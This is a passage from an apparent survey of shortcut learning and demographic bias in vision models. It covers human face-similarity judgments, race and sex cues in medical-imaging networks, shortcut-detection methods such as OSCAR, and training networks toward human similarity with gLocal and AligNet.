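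Andrews and colleagues instead used each face's score on a relevant dimension. They defined the similarity of two faces as 1 divided by the difference between their scores, then averaged this over all the pairs in a set. A set made up almost entirely of men has a higher average than an evenly mixed set because it has many similar scores.

The method was tested on groups of 100 subsets, each containing 100 pictures with a known split between two categories. If r is the share of one category, the true disparity is |2r − 1|, which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone belongs to the same category. The estimates correlated strongly with the true disparities and were competitive with those from networks trained on labels.

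The score measures how uneven a set is but not in which direction. A set with 70 percent men and one with 70 percent women both have a disparity of 0.4, so someone comparing hired with rejected applicants would also need the average score of each group. An imbalance makes a shortcut available, but a network may not have learned it.

### Annotators are not interchangeable

The masks show how much similarity judgments depend on who is judging. When Andrews and colleagues randomly reassigned the annotators to the judgments of new faces, accuracy fell from 61.7 to 52.8 percent. The network without masks reached 57.5 percent, so predicting someone's choices with another person's mask was worse than ignoring individual differences.

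The masks also carried information about annotators' backgrounds. The team trained a simple classifier to predict from a mask which of two groups an annotator belonged to, such as American or Indian. Given one annotator from each group, it would rank them correctly 86 to 88 percent of the time for nationality and ancestry. It also did better than chance for age and gender identity.

This doesn't prove that the groups look at different features. Low weights throughout a mask make a person's predicted choices more random, so the classifier may partly have detected differences in how carefully people worked. The annotators were also demographically unbalanced, and the comparison included only the two largest groups for each trait.

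In *AlignFace*, Huang, Zhang and Lim (2026) showed people a face and two edited versions of it and asked which version looked more like the original. White and Asian participants were more sensitive to the face's proportions and the height of the forehead when the face came from their own group. For faces from the other group, skin colour and cheek shape mattered more. Only 78 people made these overall judgments, so the details may not replicate, but the pattern fits a long line of research showing that people recognise faces from their own group better.

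A network that relied heavily on skin colour might therefore match one group's similarity judgments of another group's faces more closely than that group's judgments of its own faces.

### When the bias is on the human side

Comparison with human judgments can also wrongly flag a model that is less biased than people. Lyons and Morikawa (2020), in *A Linked Aggregate Code for Processing Faces*, compared people with a model that has no training. It lays a grid over the face and, at each point, measures the strength of light and dark stripes of various widths and directions, roughly as cells in the brain's primary visual cortex do.

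For faces of ten European men, the model agreed with 32 students on 64 percent of choices, slightly more often than the students agreed with each other (60 percent). Eight American students then rated the similarity of every pair among 16 faces, four each of European men, European women, East Asian men and East Asian women. The correlation between the model's similarities and the students' was only 0.34.

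Both the students and the model separated the faces by apparent race and sex. But the students packed each race into a tight cluster and saw the East Asian faces as more alike than the European ones, while the model spread the faces out more evenly. None of the students was of East Asian descent. Lyons and Morikawa attribute the difference to racial bias in the students, which the model didn't share. With so few faces and raters, this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it shows how a model's low score could reflect a fault in the human judgments it is compared with.

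*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* points out that faces that differ more in gender or race also tend to differ more in colour, local curvature and surface texture, which makes the model's separation of race and sex less surprising. Because of these second-order confounds, a network that used only skin texture could reproduce much of the human arrangement without representing anything like a social category.

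### Stereotypes in human perception

Some of the structure in human similarity judgments of faces comes from what people believe about social groups. Stolier and Freeman (2016), in *Neural pattern similarity reveals the inherent intersection of social categories*, tested this with computer-generated faces that varied in sex, race (Black, White or Asian) and emotion (angry or happy). The faces covered every combination of these traits, so no trait predicted another.

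Participants classified each face as quickly as they could by clicking an answer, while the computer tracked the mouse's path, which shows whether they were drawn towards another answer first. If the pointer bends towards "male" before the person clicks "female" for a Black woman, that suggests Black and male faces partly overlap in that person's perception. The researchers used these paths to build a dissimilarity matrix for the seven categories. They built another from ratings of how strongly people associate each category with various personality traits.

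In the first study, with 17 participants, the two matrices had a rank correlation of 0.47, so categories that shared stereotypes also tended to look more alike. Black faces drew participants towards "male", Asian faces towards "female", and both male and Black faces towards "angry". Brain scans showed a similar pattern in the right fusiform gyrus, a region that responds to faces, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, which may supply expectations about what a person is seeing.

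The faces themselves could have caused this, if the Black faces looked more like the male ones. A second study, with 26 people, used greyscale pictures matched for brightness and contrast, and statistically removed the similarities predicted by three models of image features. Each person's stereotypes still predicted how that person perceived the faces (p = 0.03). The samples are small, and the evidence is correlational because nobody changed the participants' stereotypes to see whether their perception also changed.

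If the result is right, an emotion classifier that too often labelled Black men as angry would share a human error, so the error could look like good alignment when the classifier's similarity structure is compared with people's.

### Human-like associations in trained networks

Networks can acquire such associations from ordinary pictures. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, looked for these associations in two networks, iGPT and SimCLRv2, trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair two concepts, by instead measuring the distance between the networks' representations of them.

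Suppose X and Y are pictures of men and women, and A and B are pictures about careers and families. For a picture w, let s(w) be its average cosine similarity to A minus its average similarity to B. The effect size is

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over X and Y

A positive d means that the network places men closer to careers, relative to families, than it places women.

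| Association | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with families | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| Light skin with pleasant pictures, dark skin with unpleasant ones | 1.26 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| White people with pleasant pictures, Black people with unpleasant ones | −0.62 (not significant) | −0.57 (not significant) |

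Eight of 15 associations known from people appeared in at least one of the two networks. Steed and Caliskan used a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.1. When they randomly shuffled the pictures from one test, about 10 percent of the shuffles gave significant results, as expected. With 15 associations and two networks, chance alone would produce about three significant results, and they found at least 13. Several of the tests that found no significant association used fewer than ten pictures per group, so they aren't good evidence that the bias is absent.

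Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, extended this to 131 CLIP models and 26 tests that used pictures, text or both. The associations ran in the same direction as people's in 79 percent of cases, though this figure includes harmless ones such as preferring flowers to insects. The training data affected bias most, and the network's design had very little effect. Data that developers had filtered to improve performance tended to produce more bias.

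Like people, more capable models also associated pleasant things more strongly with flowers than with insects (r = 0.56) and with musical instruments than with weapons (r = 0.78). Gender was an exception. Earlier research finds that people associate pleasant things more with women than with men, but in some of the tests the association shifted towards men as model capability increased.

Captioned training data also raised agreement with people in the surveys of object similarity. Developers who choose a model for its human-like similarity structure may therefore also get human social associations. Larger training sets may add subtler associations, according to research reviewed in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025).

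These tests measure distances, so, like other similarity comparisons, they can detect an association that never affects the network's answers. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) addresses this weakness by comparing bias in the representation with bias in image and text searches, and reports that bias carries over from the representation to the searches.

Age and body type may be more important cues to check than sex and ethnicity. *StylisticBias* (2026) tested six multimodal models and found that age and body type changed their social judgments of people about twice as much as ethnicity or gender did.

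### Asking a narrower question

One remedy is to ask people about the trait that matters for the task rather than overall similarity. The developers of the smile detector could ask which of three expressions is least like the others. Huang and colleagues similarly had 611 people compare faces on one of 20 attributes at a time, such as lip colour or the distance between the eyes.

Their study doesn't show whether people can leave sex or ethnicity out of such a judgment, because each comparison used versions of the same person's face. People may not be able to, since Andrews and colleagues' annotators didn't entirely ignore expressions when told to. Race and sex also influenced Stolier and Freeman's participants, even when they were answering a narrow question, such as whether a face was angry or happy.

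Choosing the faces differently may work better than changing the instructions. If all three people in a triplet have the same apparent sex, age group and ethnicity, those categories can't determine the odd one out. A network that represented nothing else, such as the version of FairFace that keeps only its predicted categories, would score at chance, far below people. But a network that represented other features well and used sex only for its final decision would still pass.

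### Varied annotators

Andrews and colleagues conclude that similarity data needs annotators from diverse backgrounds. Huang and colleagues likewise argue that no single measure of face similarity suits everyone. Diverse annotators help with biases that not every group shares, such as seeing another group's faces as all alike.

Averaging everyone's answers would lose some of this information. A developer could instead compare the model with each group separately and look into any case where it matches one group much better than another. This comparison can't expose a cue that every group uses. For example, if people of all backgrounds find two elderly faces alike, adding more backgrounds won't reveal that a hiring program discriminates by age.

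### Cues that people use and cues they endorse

Similarity judgments show which cues people use, but deciding whether a cue is a shortcut requires knowing which cues they would endorse for the task. The same person may use a cue they would not endorse. For example, someone may notice immediately that two job applicants are both women and still think gender is irrelevant to who gets the job.

Annotators for *A View From Somewhere* have already described what changes across the grid of faces for each dimension. Researchers could show them the same grids and ask whether that property should affect a particular decision. They could then set the weight of each rejected dimension to zero, as a mask does, and compare the model with the similarities that remain. Andrews and colleagues didn't try this.

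The answers would depend on the task. Age is a legitimate cue for a program that estimates age, and skin colour for one that matches make-up. Removing the rejected dimensions would also leave proxies for them. Without "male" and "female", the dimensions still include baldness and facial hair, and a network could infer sex from these, much as Amazon's hiring tool inferred it from the names of colleges.

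Once people have named the cues they reject, engineers can also test for those cues more directly. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used synthetic faces to study how facial attributes affect CLIP's social judgments without interference from other differences between photographs. An engineer could similarly change a face's apparent sex, keep everything else as constant as possible, and see whether the program's answer changes. This would test whether the program uses that cue, regardless of whether people do.

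## Medical images: demographic cues that people cannot see

People notice ethnicity in a face at once. Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray, but a neural network can. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard image classifiers to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

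They scored the networks by AUC. For the category "Black", this is the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen Black patient than to a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On scans from hospitals that supplied no training scans, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 for chest X-rays and about 0.9 for chest CT. It was 0.81 for mammograms.

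### Looking for the cue

The networks might have been inferring race from something else that differs between groups, so Gichoya and colleagues tried to predict race from the likely candidates. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the recorded diagnoses at most 0.61, and breast density with age 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. However, when they trained a network on scans with the same mix of diseases in each group, its AUC fell to 0.75, so the networks may have relied partly on disease. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding scans, and the smaller training set may also explain part of the drop.

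They also degraded the images to find out where the cue was. Networks still recognised race after a filter had removed everything except fine detail, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Darkening the bones made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. They found no region or level of detail that the networks depended on.

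Other kinds of scan may contain less information about race. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately, and poorly at other institutions. Their race predictions seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists, each with over ten years' experience of chest imaging, guessed the sex, age and race of the patients in 480 X-rays. They did fairly well on sex, much worse on age and only marginally better than chance on race. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of CheXzero, a network trained on X-rays and their written reports. Its AUC was 0.92 for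 sex, 0.94 for picking out patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for picking out Black patients. The radiologists had no practice at the task, so they might improve with training.

### A dimension with no human counterpart

People's similarity judgments of faces have a dimension for race, but radiologists' judgments of medical images can't have one if radiologists can't see race in them. A network's race dimension would therefore stand out as one that people lack.

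But a network that had found a real sign of disease would also have a dimension that radiologists lack. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that predicted patients' pain from knee X-rays and helped account for previously unexplained racial differences in pain. Flagging that network because it differed from experts would have been a false alarm.

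People wouldn't be able to tell which kind of dimension it was by looking at the images, because the X-rays that scored highest on a race dimension would have nothing visible in common. By contrast, when Mahner and colleagues found that VGG-16's animal dimension included cages, anybody could see the wire mesh.

An overall similarity score might not reveal the race dimension, since a cue that accounts for only a small share of the network's distances barely lowers the score. Patient records contain the information about race that radiologists can't see in the scans. A hospital could use them to build a single-hypothesis matrix, like those of Bracci and colleagues, with 0 for each pair of patients with the same self-reported race and 1 for every other pair. If this matrix correlated with the network's distances after controlling for disease, race would be affecting which scans the network treats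 as similar, but the correlation wouldn't show that race affects the diagnosis.

### Encoding race without using it

The usual way to look for race in a diagnostic network is to freeze the network, remove its final layer and train a new final layer to predict race. If the new layer succeeds, the network encodes race, meaning its internal activity contains that information. Glocker and colleagues showed that almost any network passes this test. They applied it to four versions of the DenseNet-121 network, using 127,118 chest X-rays from the larger CheXpert collection.

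| What the frozen network had learned from | AUC, White | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never processed a medical scan, so it can't have learned race as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Its features were general enough that a new layer could predict race from them. A diagnostic network with the same score may also contain information about race without its final layer using it.

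They then looked at the main directions in which the networks' activity varied. In a network they had trained to predict disease, sex and race together, the first direction mostly separated the sexes, the second separated healthy from diseased patients, and race appeared in the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles to each other, so a network can encode race strongly and still diagnose along a direction that is largely unrelated to race. In the ordinary diagnostic network, none of the first four directions visibly separated patients by race or sex.

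The ordinary network still detected 72 percent of pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 78 percent in White patients after the researchers resampled the test scans to equalise age and disease frequency. Resampling did remove a different gap, in how often the network wrongly labelled Black patients healthy, so that gap probably came from the make-up of the test set. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the network used race to diagnose effusions, but they warn that their plots could miss a weak effect.

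### Turning the encoding up and down

A more direct approach is to change how much a network encodes about a demographic trait and see whether its mistakes change. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this for age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They added a second output, which predicted the patient's age, to a network that detects pleural effusion. During training, they could strengthen the signal from this output so that the network encoded more about age, or reverse it so that the network encoded less. They trained 125 networks, using 25 settings with five random starts each.

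For each network, Brown and colleagues measured how accurately a new final layer could predict age, and how much the rates of correct and false detections varied with the patient's age. If these two measures rise together across the networks, age information is contributing to the unequal performance, and they call this shortcut learning. Age may be a legitimate cue, since many diseases become more common with age, so they count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes the network less fair without making it considerably more accurate.

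They checked the method by removing scans from the training set to weaken or strengthen the link between age and effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with more age information treated age groups less equally.

| Training set | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | About 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
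| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.67 |

The method flagged the biased set but not the balanced one. The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that encoding an attribute is different from using it. A test of encoding alone would have rated networks that encoded age about equally well the same, but their performance changed by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of patient age after balanced training and by 47 percent after biased training.

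Brown and colleagues also found a shortcut based on race in networks that detect an enlarged heart (correlation 0.47). They found no shortcut based on age in a skin classifier's diagnoses of acne, although patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average and the classifier performed unequally across ages. But the acne result was close, with a correlation of 0.18 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.22 (p = 0.02) in the original effusion data, which counted as a shortcut.

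### Moving to a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report results that seem at first to contradict this. They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, another collection of chest X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the demographic attribute, the training method and its settings. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps between groups in the rate of errors most likely to delay treatment. The correlation was 0.82 for age in judging whether a scan was normal, 0.71 for race in detecting effusion, and 0.59 for sex in detecting collapsed lung.

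The two results are compatible. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared networks trained for the same diagnosis on the same collection of images. Brown and colleagues also found that networks trained on one biased set were less fair when they encoded demographic information more strongly, but this relationship did not hold across networks from different training sets. The strength of encoding may therefore help a developer choose among versions of one network, though no particular level shows that a network uses a shortcut.

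On scans from the original hospital, several training methods closed the gaps between groups with little loss of accuracy, but the benefit was unreliable at other hospitals. For detecting effusion, networks that were fairer across age groups at the original hospital were also fairer elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For detecting collapsed lung, networks that were fairer across groups defined by both sex and race tended to be less fair elsewhere (−0.50). The correlation was negative for 5 of the 16 pairings of a medical finding with a demographic attribute.

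One network trained on CheXpert labeled sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate. On MIMIC-CXR, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. On average, choosing the network that encoded the demographic attribute least gave smaller gaps in error rates between groups at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Choosing a network that encodes the attribute weakly is therefore a useful precaution, even though encoding doesn't prove that a network uses the attribute.

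Studies from 2025 and 2026 extend this work to foundation models, which are trained on large datasets for many uses. Yang, Liu and colleagues compared CheXzero with radiologists on 666 X-rays. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but the share of disease it missed varied more between demographic groups. This comparison doesn't require people to see race in the images, because it uses only diagnoses and patient records. The larger gaps could still have causes other than a shortcut. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between encoding and use to foundation models, and *ShortKit-ML* (2026) combines several kinds of shortcut test in one framework for medical images.

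### Comparing where networks look

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* compares the image regions that a suspect network relies on with those that a classifier of a sensitive attribute relies on. The method, OSCAR, checks a network that detects effusions for a suspected sex shortcut as follows.

1. Train two more networks on scans in which sex and effusion are unrelated. One, the baseline, detects effusion. The other identifies the patient's sex.
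2. For every test scan, compute a heat map for each of the three networks that shows how much each part of the scan contributed to the answer.
3. Divide the scans into regions, average the heat map within each region, and rank the regions from most to least important.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all the test scans. Each network now has a single list of ranks.
5. Correlate the suspect network's list with the sex classifier's, after removing what the baseline's list can predict about each.

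The last step gives a partial correlation. If r is the ordinary correlation between two lists, and T, S and B stand for the suspect network, the sex classifier and the baseline, it equals

(r(T,S) − r(T,B) · r(S,B)) / √[(1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(S,B)²)]

Suppose the baseline's list correlates at 0.5 with the suspect network's and at 0.4 with the sex classifier's. If the suspect network's and sex classifier's lists correlate at 0.2, the partial correlation is 0, because their shared resemblance to the baseline explains all of their correlation. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.76. The team judged significance by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, and mapped how much each region added to the result.

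The researchers built a strong association with sex into each of three image collections. The X-ray training set contained 4,975 scans of women with effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without effusion and 25 of men with it. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blond hair was associated with women. In a set of brain scans, Alzheimer's disease was associated with men.

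The table gives the partial correlations and the suspect network's accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of label and sex it classified least accurately. The last column shows the same measure after the team used the maps to weaken the regions linked to sex and strengthen those linked to the task.

| Images and network | Partial correlation | Worst-group accuracy | After reweighting regions |
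|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet-50 | 0.96–0.97 | 21% | 75% |
| Faces, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 17% | 38% |
| Chest X-rays, ResNet-50 | 0.90–0.92 | 26% | 30% |
| Chest X-rays, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 35% | 33% |
| Brain scans, 3D ResNet-50 | 0.89 | Not given | Not tried |

As a control, the team gradually raised the share of opposite cases to 40 percent of the training set. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. The partial correlations changed little when the team repeated the training from different random starts. When the team randomly shuffled the positions of the values in the maps, reweighting lowered overall accuracy on average.

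The team also repeated the encoding test. When the X-ray ResNet-50 was trained with only 25 of each opposite case, a new final layer could predict sex from its features with an AUC of 0.92. After balanced training, the AUC was still 0.91, although the network did much better on its worst group. This agrees with Brown and colleagues' result for age.

OSCAR detects shortcuts more convincingly than it locates cues that people cannot see. On faces, the maps highlighted areas such as the lower face, and weakening those areas removed much of the fault. On X-rays, the important regions were scattered across the chest, and weakening them hardly helped. The team suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be part of the cue. The cue for race could be even harder to locate, since Gichoya and colleagues found information about race in nearly every part of the image.

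The planted associations were also extreme, holding for 99.5 percent of the training images of faces and chests and about 98 percent of the brain scans. By contrast, effusion patients in the hospital data that Brown and colleagues used were on average only three years older than the others. Worst-group accuracy, computed from the same patient records, had already revealed the planted faults, so OSCAR mainly adds their location.

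This test could give false alarms because two networks can use the same part of a scan for different reasons. It could also miss a shortcut that the baseline shares, since the partial correlation removes whatever the baseline can explain. Balancing the training set for sex makes a sex shortcut less useful to the baseline, but the baseline may still have learned one.

### Removing only the suspected cue

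A counterfactual image shows what a scan would have looked like with one thing changed. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) uses these images to test for visible shortcuts such as pacemakers, which treat heart disease and so often appear in heart patients' X-rays.

Their program adds noise to an X-ray, then removes the noise with a diffusion model like the one used for the visual anagrams. At each step, a separate classifier that recognises pacemakers steers the image towards one without a pacemaker. The program also finds the small area that has to change and restores the original everywhere else. The researchers then run the diagnostic network on both versions. If its confidence in heart disease drops when only the pacemaker has been removed, the network was using the pacemaker.

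To validate the test, they trained networks on datasets in which 100, 75 or 50 percent of the diseased patients had the suspected cue. Removing the cue should most affect the networks trained on the most biased datasets. Besides pacemakers, they tested chest drains in X-rays and rulers in photographs of skin lesions. They report that the method can detect and quantify shortcuts in realistic settings.

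Changing a cue in a scan and observing the network's answer is better evidence that the network uses the cue than any correlation. This is harder to do for race because, although a radiologist can check that an edit removed only a pacemaker, they can't check that an edit changed the scan's race without also adding or removing signs of disease. Only another classifier could judge that edit, and it might itself be responding to the wrong features. Limiting the edit to a small area wouldn't work either if the cue is spread over the whole scan.

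### Asking a person about a discovered feature

Both OSCAR and counterfactual editing start with a specific feature that someone already suspects is a shortcut. Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, instead let a program propose features and ask a person which are legitimate. The program learns to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and rebuild the image from them. It then finds the numbers that differ most between classes. To show what one of these numbers represents, it changes only that number and rebuilds the image so the person can see the effect.

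In a set of chest X-rays for diagnosing COVID-19, one of the most predictive numbers controlled how the patient was positioned. Patients with COVID-19 appeared closer to the scanner, and a person can see that this is not a sign of disease. In a set of lemon photographs, the method revealed that most of the bad lemons were shown in close-up, a shortcut that the researchers believe nobody had reported before. In each of six collections of images and sound recordings, the shortcut was among the three most predictive numbers.

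Müller and colleagues thus ask people which cues they would endorse, something that similarity judgments of faces couldn't reveal. But people have to understand the change they see on the screen. If one number controlled race in a chest X-ray, a radiologist watching the image change would have no reason to connect the change with race. Rebuilt images also tend to lose fine detail, where Gichoya and colleagues found some of the information about race. And the method examines a collection of images, so a particular network may not have learned the shortcuts it finds there.

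The methods differ in what someone must have before starting.

| Method | What it needs | What it would miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity judgments by radiologists | Radiologists' time | Cues with a small share of the network's activity; confuses shortcuts with overlooked signs of disease |
| New final layer on a frozen network | Each patient's attribute | Confuses encoding with use |
| Changing the encoding | Each patient's attribute and many retrained networks | Attributes that nobody named |
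| OSCAR | Each patient's attribute, balanced training scans and scans that line up | Shortcuts that the baseline shares |
| Counterfactual images | A named cue and examples with and without it | Other cues; edits that nobody can check |
| A person judging discovered features | Diagnoses and someone who can interpret the pictures | Features that people can't recognise; whether a given network uses them |

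Patient records often don't include the attribute these tests need. Of the six public X-ray collections Yang, Zhang and colleagues used, only MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert record patients' race.

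## Training models toward human similarity

Brown and colleagues tested for an age shortcut by changing how strongly networks encoded age and checking whether their errors changed. Researchers can similarly change how closely a network's groupings of images match people's. If a network groups images differently from people because it relies on a shortcut, training it to group them as people do should weaken that reliance.

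Training a network toward human similarity judgments is a stronger test than surveying pretrained models, which differ in data, objective and size. Training changes the similarity structure of a single network and holds most of those factors constant. The test still needs a control to show that any effect comes from the human judgments rather than the extra training. It also needs test images in which the spurious cue and the intended one predict different labels.

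A small example shows how changing the similarities could help. Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers. The first is 1 for a cow or −1 for a camel, and the second is 3 for grass or −3 for sand. A developer labels one cow on grass, at (1, 3), and one camel on sand, at (−1, −3). New pictures get the label of the nearer example. A cow on sand, at (1, −3), is 6 units from the labeled cow and 2 from the labeled camel, so it gets the label "camel". If training shrinks the background number to a sixth of its size, the distances become 1 and 2, and the cow on sand gets the label "cow".

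The network still encodes information about the background, and a classifier that gave that information six times the weight would undo the change. Training also shrinks the background's influence only if doing so helps the model predict the human judgments. It may not help with the THINGS judgments, because they use only one photograph of each object. Greenery behind the animals could even help a model predict that people group animals together.

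### Aligning the broad structure and keeping the detail

The linear probing described earlier was an early way of training models toward human similarity. Muttenthaler and colleagues showed that it raised agreement with people on new objects, but not whether it made a network more useful. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) found that the most straightforward version of this training makes networks considerably worse at learning new classes.

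Researchers expected human judgments to help because ordinary training doesn't require a network to learn how similar classes are to each other. A network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet classes has to separate the classes, but it doesn't have to represent tabby cats as closer to other cats than to raccoons.

The method replaces a photograph's activations x with Wx + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a constant shift. Let L_global be the average of −log p over all the human choices, where p is the probability that the odd-one-out formula gives to the pair people kept together. The naive version minimises

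L_global + λ‖W‖²

The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. People's choices on THINGS depend mostly on broad categories, so a matrix can predict them without preserving the difference between two breeds of cat. When the matrix is trained only to predict these choices, the penalty favors losing such details.

The improved version, called gLocal, minimises

(1 − α)L_global + αL_local + λ‖W − cI‖²

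Here I is the identity matrix, and c is the average of W's diagonal entries. The last term therefore penalises any change other than uniform rescaling. L_local compares each image's similarities to other images before and after the transformation, giving the most weight to its closest neighbours. The number α sets the balance between matching human judgments and preserving these neighbourhoods.

The table gives results for one large CLIP model. Few-shot accuracy is the share of pictures that a new classifier labels correctly after training on five examples per class. Anomaly detection means spotting pictures that don't belong to a known class, and its score is an AUC multiplied by 100.

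| Measure | Original | Naive | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with THINGS choices | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Images that kept their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Few-shot accuracy, average | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Anomaly detection, average | 90.16 | 92.79 | 95.19 |

The naive and gLocal versions agree with people equally often, but their few-shot accuracy differs by 22 points. A developer who looked only at the similarity score would not have known that the naive version had lost so much accuracy.

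gLocal helped most where broad categories matter. Entity-13 has 13 very broad classes, each tested on different kinds of object from those in its training pictures. On this test, the same CLIP model improved from 65.3 to 71.9 percent. On the 100 narrower classes of CIFAR-100, it improved by less than a percentage point, and two other CLIP models got slightly worse.

Networks trained on ImageNet labels improved only on Entity-13 and a similar test, and they did not get better at anomaly detection. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that these networks lack some of the concepts people use to organise objects. If so, no linear transformation could recover those concepts. This is discouraging for shortcut removal, because texture bias is best documented in networks trained on ImageNet labels.

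As a control, the team altered the judgments so that the odd one out was never the object people had chosen, then fitted the transformation again. Performance either did not change or fell substantially, so the benefits came from people's actual judgments.

### AligNet: generating more judgments

Adding concepts that a network lacks requires changing the network itself, which takes far more data. When researchers fine-tuned networks directly on the THINGS judgments, the networks overfitted to the 1,854 pictures and almost always became worse at learning ImageNet classes from one example.

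Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* by using a model to generate most of the judgments. The paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, but the figures here come from the preprint.

They first made a teacher out of SigLIP-So400m, a large model trained on captioned pictures. They kept its weights fixed and added a transformation much like gLocal's, fitted to the THINGS judgments. They used probabilities instead of single choices for the fitting, so that the teacher's predictions would also be uncertain where people disagree. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2 to 61.7 percent, close to the noise ceiling.

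The teacher then sorted the roughly 1.3 million ImageNet training pictures into clusters. A program drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher gave a probability for each possible pair. This collection of labelled triplets is called AligNet.

In the last step, the team fine-tuned other networks, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. If p stands for the teacher's three probabilities on a triplet and q for the student's, training minimises

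Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

averaged over triplets. The first term is zero when student and teacher agree exactly. The second keeps the student's weights θ close to their original values θ₀, so that the student doesn't forget what it had learned.

No person judged any of the 10 million triplets. If the teacher places cows near other grassland animals partly because of the grass, and the THINGS judgments don't correct this, the students learn to treat the grass as part of human similarity.

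### How much closer the networks came to people

The team also collected new human judgments, called Levels, to test the students. After exclusions, the dataset has odd-one-out choices from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. Some triplets show three quite different things, others show three pictures from one category, and the rest show two pictures from one category and one from another.

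The largest gains came on triplets of quite different things. The table includes a control in which students learned from the same teacher without its human-fitted transformation.

| Student | Original | Taught by the unaligned teacher | Taught by the aligned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet labels | 36.1% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa, trained to write captions | 43.0% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
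| SigLIP ViT-B | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 57.4% | 49.4% | 68.6% |

The aligned students exceeded the human ceiling of 61.9 percent. They can do this because the correct answer is the majority choice, which individual people often don't pick.

On triplets from a single category, the students scored between 58.9 and 62.9 percent, compared with 40.8 to 62.9 percent for the original networks. This improvement is surprising because the THINGS judgments contain little information about such fine distinctions. On triplets with two pictures from one category, all the students reached at least 93 percent. The students also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On triplets of quite different things, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

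The control shows how much of each improvement came from the human judgments. The ViT-B gained 20 points from copying a better model that had never been fitted to human judgments, and adding those judgments gained it 12 more. Copying this unaligned teacher reduced DINOv2's agreement, so its whole improvement depended on the human judgments.

Some of the changes seem to remove a background or texture cue. The original ViT-B placed lizards near certain plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background. After alignment, it placed them near other animals. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives another example, in which people pick the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to features such as background colour and texture. In a map of one unaligned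 classifier's activity, a buffalo, a spider and a patch of grass lie close together, and alignment moves them far apart.

These examples show which pictures the original ViT-B treated as similar, rather than how it would label them. It may have recognised lizards well even though it placed them near fruit, since it already matched the majority's choice of odd one out in 89 percent of triplets with two pictures from one category.

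### What the robustness tests measured

The team tested the students on several collections of difficult pictures, each time training a new linear classifier on the frozen network.

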